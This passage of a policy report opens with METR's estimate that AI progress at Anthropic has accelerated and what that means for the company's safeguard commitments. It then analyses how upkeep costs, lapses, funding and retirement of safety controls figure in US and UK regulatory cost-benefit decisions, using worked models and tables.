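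On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on a broad index of AI abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, a six-month gap between risk reports now covers nearly as much progress as a year used to, and Anthropic would have to publish about twice as often to keep its evidence as current as before.

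The finding also matters for one of Anthropic's commitments. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Less than three months later, METR's best guess was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

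The evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold is not decisive, though METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so on a simple calculation AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just below the threshold of two. With so much uncertainty, Anthropic would need the promised safeguards in place well before its best estimate reached two. Outsiders can't easily check how close Anthropic is, because it redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing.

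## How upkeep cost should enter safety decisions

The main rules in the United States and Britain for deciding whether to adopt, keep or retire a safety control all count the cost of upkeep. But they are usually based on the assumption that somebody will keep doing the work.

### Cost-benefit analysis

US agencies generally compare the cost of a proposed safety rule with the harm it would prevent, both in dollars. This requires a value for preventing a death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2m to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Railroad Administration, uses that value for 2025, up from $9.1m for 2012. The NRC values avoiding radiation exposure at $5,200 per person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. It calculated this from a value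 of $9m per death prevented, in 2014 dollars.

The ferry company's fire-suppression system costs $1m to buy and $150,000 a year to maintain for 20 years. The table shows how often it would have to save a life to be worth the money, valuing each life at $14.2m and ignoring injuries and damage to the boat.

| Decision | Cost per year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and maintain it, 3% discount rate | $217,000 | One death prevented every 65 years |
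| Buy and maintain it, 7% discount rate | $244,000 | One death prevented every 58 years |
| Keep maintaining a system already bought | $150,000 | One death prevented every 95 years |

Once a company has bought a safety control, the only cost that matters in deciding whether to keep it is upkeep, as with train protection. A control can therefore be worth keeping even if it wasn't worth buying, and rising upkeep can make it sensible to drop one that was.

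The 7% rate in the White House guidance represents the return on private investment that a rule might displace. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the short-lived 2023 revision, explains that the revision replaced this rate with the "shadow price of capital". Under that approach, analysts scale up the costs that displace investment instead of discounting every future year more heavily, so distant upkeep costs count for more.

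### The British test

British employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the meaning to a 1949 court judgment, under which an owner can reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Employers may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE has no formula for how much more, but one of its divisions starts from costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones.

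HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $2.9m, a fifth of the US transportation figure. But with a factor of 10, a British company might have to spend up to $29m to prevent one death, twice the US figure.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* lets companies count operation, training, extra maintenance and continuing production losses as costs. But companies can't use the analysis to reject established good practice unless their alternative is at least as effective. High upkeep costs are therefore mainly an argument against measures that go beyond good practice.

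HSE also lets companies discount future costs more heavily than future safety benefits, which favours controls with high upkeep. In its example, a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life at £9,283, so if the company must spend up to 10 times the benefit, it might have to spend about £93,000. A hypothetical safeguard that removed the risk for £25,000 plus £3,000 a year in upkeep would cost £100,000 over the 25 years without discounting, but discounting the upkeep could bring the total below £93,000.

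| | No discounting | Costs at 3.5%, benefits at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Upkeep over 25 years | £75,000 | £49,400 |
| Total cost | £100,000 | £74,400 |
| Benefit multiplied by 10 | £92,800 | £76,900 |

The company would have to install the safeguard if it used discounting, but could otherwise argue that the safeguard costs too much. This example uses HSE's casualty values from 2003. At HSE's current value for a death, the 20 deaths alone would count for £11,320 before the factor of 10, so the case for the safeguard is now stronger.

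The factor also applies to testing. For the shutdown system tested every year instead of every three, a factor of 10 lowers the break-even cost of an unprotected event from £1.7m to about £170,000.

The government's discount rates are changing. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard rate of 3.5% and a rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life. The independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommends 3% for both, with the value of health rising over time to offset the higher rate. It reserves a 1.5% rate for projects whose benefits come mainly when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparation. Most industrial safety controls would not qualify, because explosions don't happen mainly at such times.

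According to WDEZ, a US radio station, the Treasury said it would cut the standard rate to 3%, with details due at the October 2026 budget. At 3%, the present value of the upkeep in the example would be about £52,200, only 6% more than at 3.5%.

A study supported by the Health Foundation, a British charity, examined how five industries, including aviation and nuclear power, make safety decisions. These industries use reasonable practicability to show that they have controlled their risks, whereas healthcare has few clear principles for weighing cost against safety. A hospital deciding whether to pay for AI monitoring therefore has less guidance than a refinery deciding how often to test a valve.

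### The NRC's backfit rule

A backfit is a change to an existing nuclear plant, or to its required procedures, that results from a new or changed Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requirement. Under eCFR's *Backfitting*, current to July 2026, the NRC can normally impose one only if it would substantially increase protection and the costs are justified. The NRC weighs factors including "installation and continuing costs" and the cost of shutting the plant down to do the work.

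The cost test does not apply when a plant needs the change to comply with existing rules or to provide adequate protection. Cost can then influence only the choice between acceptable methods. An appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it was ambiguous on this point, according to the NRC.

The word "substantial" makes this test stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small improvements. An extra check that costs $2,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of expected harm would pass a cost-benefit test, but the NRC might be unable to require it because the improvement is so small. The rule covers only plants' equipment, design, procedures and organisation, so the 2026 cut to the NRC's own inspection hours did not have to pass a similar test.

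The NRC wants to limit new requirements further. In July 2026 it proposed a broad update of reactor licensing (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would make it harder for the NRC to require design changes during construction, partly by no longer accepting greater standardisation as a reason to change a certified design.

A separate proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". Operators could instead ignore projected public doses below 25 millirem a year, a quarter of the legal limit, and use cost-benefit analysis above that level, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If avoiding one person-rem is valued at $5,200, eliminating a yearly dose of 20 millirem to each of 1,000 people would be worth $104,000 a year. An operator would not have to consider a filter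 that did this, even if it cost only $10,000 a year to run.

### Allowing for a lapse

Safety measures provide benefits only while somebody maintains them, but HSE's guide to cost-benefit analysis says that "the benefits will recur year upon year". The following model, which is the author's own and uses invented numbers, illustrates how to allow for a lapse in maintenance.

Suppose a control costs K to buy and m a year to maintain, and prevents harm worth b a year. The discount rate is r, and the yearly chance that the control lapses for good is q. After t years, the chance that the control still works is e^(−qt), and discounting multiplies the value of that year by e^(−rt). Adding up all future years gives an expected net value of

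(b − m)/(r + q) − K

Control A might be a guard patrol, which is cheap to start but needs constant staffing. Control B might be a strong fence. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and r is 5%.

| | A (patrol) | B (fence) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost, K | 1 | 3 |
| Yearly upkeep, m | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Yearly benefit, b | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Net value if neither lapses | 7 | 6 |
| Yearly chance of lapse, q | 10% | 2% |
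| Net value allowing for lapse | 1.7 | 3.4 |

A is better if neither control can lapse, but B is worth about twice as much once the model includes lapses. The same reversal occurs at any discount rate from 3% to 7%. If B's chance of lapse is 2% a year, A is better only if its own chance is below about 4% a year. The company therefore only has to judge whether the patrol is likely to last longer than about 25 years on average, and doesn't need a precise figure for q.

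In the formula, q has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the discount rate can be made instead as an equivalent adjustment to yearly net benefits. They recommend adjusting the benefits for the risk of obsolescence, and the same approach suits lapses. An analyst would multiply each year's net benefit by the chance that the control still works, which keeps the assumption visible and lets it differ between controls. By their account, the Treasury's current rate includes a 1% allowance for obsolescence and other risks, which is the same for a fence as for a patrol.

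### Where the model fails

The result depends on assumptions that are often wrong. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| The owner finds and reverses each lapse after two years on average | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Both controls are useful for only 15 years | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Upkeep bills continue after a lapse | −2.3 | 3.1 |

The second row shows how much it helps to notice a lapse. If owners restore lapsed controls at a yearly rate s, and restoring them costs nothing, the formula becomes

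(b − m)(r + s)/(r(r + q + s)) − K

When s is 50%, A recovers most of its lost value and narrowly beats B. Finding lapsed controls through inspections can therefore be nearly as valuable as preventing the lapses.

A is also the better choice if the control's useful life is under about 17 years, even though A is more likely to lapse, because B has too little time to make up for its higher purchase cost. Many software controls become outdated much sooner than that, so for them a low purchase cost may matter more than durability.

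The last row describes a control that people pay for but don't maintain properly. Alaska Airlines paid mechanics to grease the jackscrew on flight 261, but the grease never reached the threads. If this happens to A, the upkeep bills eventually add up to more than the patrol was ever worth. People may also take less care because they rely on a control that no longer works. In the original model, extra harm of only $125,000 a year after a lapse would cancel all of A's value.

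The chance that a control will lapse is rarely the same from year to year. In the Dallas smoke alarm study, the share of alarms still working fell by about 19% a year between the second and fourth years, 30% a year between the fourth and sixth, and 14% a year between the sixth and eighth. These figures come from comparing different groups of homes, but they suggest that 10% a year is not too high an estimate for a control that nobody supervises.

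Lapses can also happen together. A budget cut may end the patrol, the alarm tests and the fence repairs in the same year, so several controls with separate values of q can offer less protection than the model predicts. The chance of lapse also depends on how much the owner spends, so a more complete model would also include the choice of maintenance intervals, as Yuan and colleagues' does.

A company could also misuse the model by predicting that it would neglect a control, so that the control looks like a poor investment and the company can avoid buying it. A regulator should therefore use q to compare controls or to demand better funding, and should not accept a company's predicted neglect as an excuse for less protection.

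### Keeping upkeep funded

The model can also estimate the value of secure funding. If a funding arrangement cut A's chance of lapse from 10% to 2%, A's net value would rise from $1.7m to $4.7m. A's net value would stay above B's as long as the arrangement cost less than $90,000 a year.

One option is to set aside money for upkeep at the start. US reactor owners already have to guarantee money for dismantling their plants. The ferry company would need about $2.2m to cover 20 years of upkeep, assuming the fund earned 3% a year. This would more than triple the initial outlay, but the company would see the full cost before committing. Setting money aside this way might also help commuter railways, which get far more federal money for buying equipment than for running it.

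Such a fund will run short if the estimate behind it is too low. If the ferry company's bills grew by 3% a year instead of staying flat, the $2.2m would run out in the 16th year. The NRC has proposed letting owners of some new reactors use their own dismantling estimates, which could be lower than its standard amounts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. A lower figure may be right for a small reactor, but the owner also has an incentive to estimate low.

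Fees instead provide money every year. The NRC must recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) gives a proposed budget of $971.5m, of which about $152m is excluded and roughly $820m must be recovered. Fees protect the agency's income better than they protect any particular task, and the NRC cut its inspection hours despite having them. Companies that pay for inspections also have a reason to lobby for fewer of them.

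Legal duties matter because employers bear only a small part of the harm. Of the £2,264,000 that HSE assigns to a workplace death, employers pay £111,200, or about 5%. The victims and their families bear most of the rest. Suppose a control costs £20,000 a year to maintain and prevents one death every 50 years. It is worth about £45,000 a year to society but only £2,200 to the employer, so an employer that looked only at its own costs would let it lapse. Employers have a stronger incentive to maintain controls that prevent major accidents, which can also destroy the plant and damage the company's reputation and share price.

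A duty to maintain a control needs enforcement. North Sea operators had such duties, yet their maintenance backlogs more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2014. A duty is easier to enforce if it specifies a result, such as a valve that closes within ten seconds, because an inspector can test the valve without relying on maintenance records.

Controls that need less attention may last longest. A fence needs fewer people than a patrol, and a plant that stores less of a toxic chemical has less to protect. Designers can also make failures obvious, for example with a spring-loaded valve that closes when it loses power. This causes some unnecessary shutdowns but leaves fewer hidden faults.

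### Retiring a control

No control has to last forever, and keeping a useless one wastes money. Retiring a control openly is safer than letting it lapse, because the people who relied on it can adjust. An owner can make the decision less arbitrary by stating in advance what would justify retiring the control. The criteria below are suggestions based on the cases in rail, nuclear power, aviation, process plants and AI.

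| Reason to retire a control | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| The hazard has gone | The plant no longer holds the chemical, or nobody uses the AI model |
| Another control does the same job | That control passes its tests with the old one switched off |
| Upkeep costs more than the harm prevented | The spending that would really stop is more than the benefit, even on cautious assumptions |
| Parts or skilled staff have run out | A replacement is already working |

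The table leaves out a low number of accidents and the control's age, because neither shows that a control is no longer needed.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let plants make more such changes without prior approval. A plant could use a computer model of accident risk to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. This could remove paperwork for harmless changes. But such models rely on assumed failure rates for the remaining equipment, and those rates depend on its upkeep. Several minimal increases can also add up, so the NRC or the plant would need to track the total.

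Temporarily removing a control can provide better evidence than a forecast. A company could stop an inspection at a random half of its sites, or a hospital could run its alert model without showing the alerts. The trial must be large enough. If 30 sites go a year without the control and have no accidents, the true rate could still be as high as one accident per site every ten years, at 95% confidence. For rare disasters, organizations should instead count faults that the control would have caught and other checks missed. They should not run a trial if one failure could kill many people and no backup exists.

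If a trial could show how much a control is worth, that is a reason not to remove the control permanently. Suppose upkeep costs $0.5m a year and the yearly benefit is equally likely to be $0.1m or $0.8m. The average benefit is $0.45m, so removing the control would save $50,000 a year on average. But suppose a year of trials at a few sites would reveal the true benefit. Keeping the control elsewhere during that year costs about $50,000 on average, and there is a 50% chance of finding that the control is worth $0.3m a year after upkeep. At a 5% discount rate, waiting is worth about $2.8m more than removing the control permanently. Freeman and Groom recommend valuing the option to wait when a decision is irreversible, instead of adjusting the discount rate.

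Keeping the ability to restore a safety control also costs money. The owner has to keep spare parts, training records and some people who know the work, and should subtract that expense from the expected saving. The owner also needs to decide beforehand which result would lead to restoring the control, who will check for it, and by what date. The NRC has not defined what would trigger the return of inspections, which leaves room for argument when the evidence arrives.

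### Money for better controls

Critics of keeping weak controls argue that the money could save more lives elsewhere. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* makes a similar case for using consistent values per life. It predicts that this would increase spending on some risks and curb it where the benefits don't justify the cost. For example, in 2010 the FRA forecast that train protection would cost about 20 times its safety benefit. Spending on one control can also reduce spending on another. The FAA's equipment shortfall, for instance, may reduce spending on its older systems.

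The usual objection is that companies and governments seldom put the savings back into safety. BP's cuts reduced training and upkeep at Texas City, and investigators did not report an equal increase in other protection. The NRC expects nearly all the rules on its fiscal 2026 list to save money for itself and the industry, but neither is thereby committed to spending the savings on safety. These examples don't prove that reinvestment is rare. BP was cutting costs across its refineries, not replacing weak controls with better ones, and some nuclear operators may spend their savings on equipment.

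If a control's upkeep costs more than the harm it prevents, cost-benefit analysis favours retiring it even if the owner keeps the money. If the control is worth its cost but less effective than an alternative, the analysis favours retiring it only if the owner spends the money on the alternative. Suppose an existing control costs $1m a year and prevents $1.5m of harm, while another would prevent $4m for the same money. Switching would raise the net benefit by $2.5m a year, while cutting the old control and keeping the money would lower it by $0.5m.

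If p is the chance that the owner buys the better control, the expected gain from the cut is

4p + 1 × (1 − p) − 1.5 = 3p − 0.5

in millions of dollars a year. The cut is worthwhile overall if p is more than about 17%. But the people at risk gain nothing from money the owner keeps, and for them p has to be more than 37.5%. A regulator could avoid guessing at p by letting the owner stop paying for the old control only after the better one is working and has its own upkeep budget.
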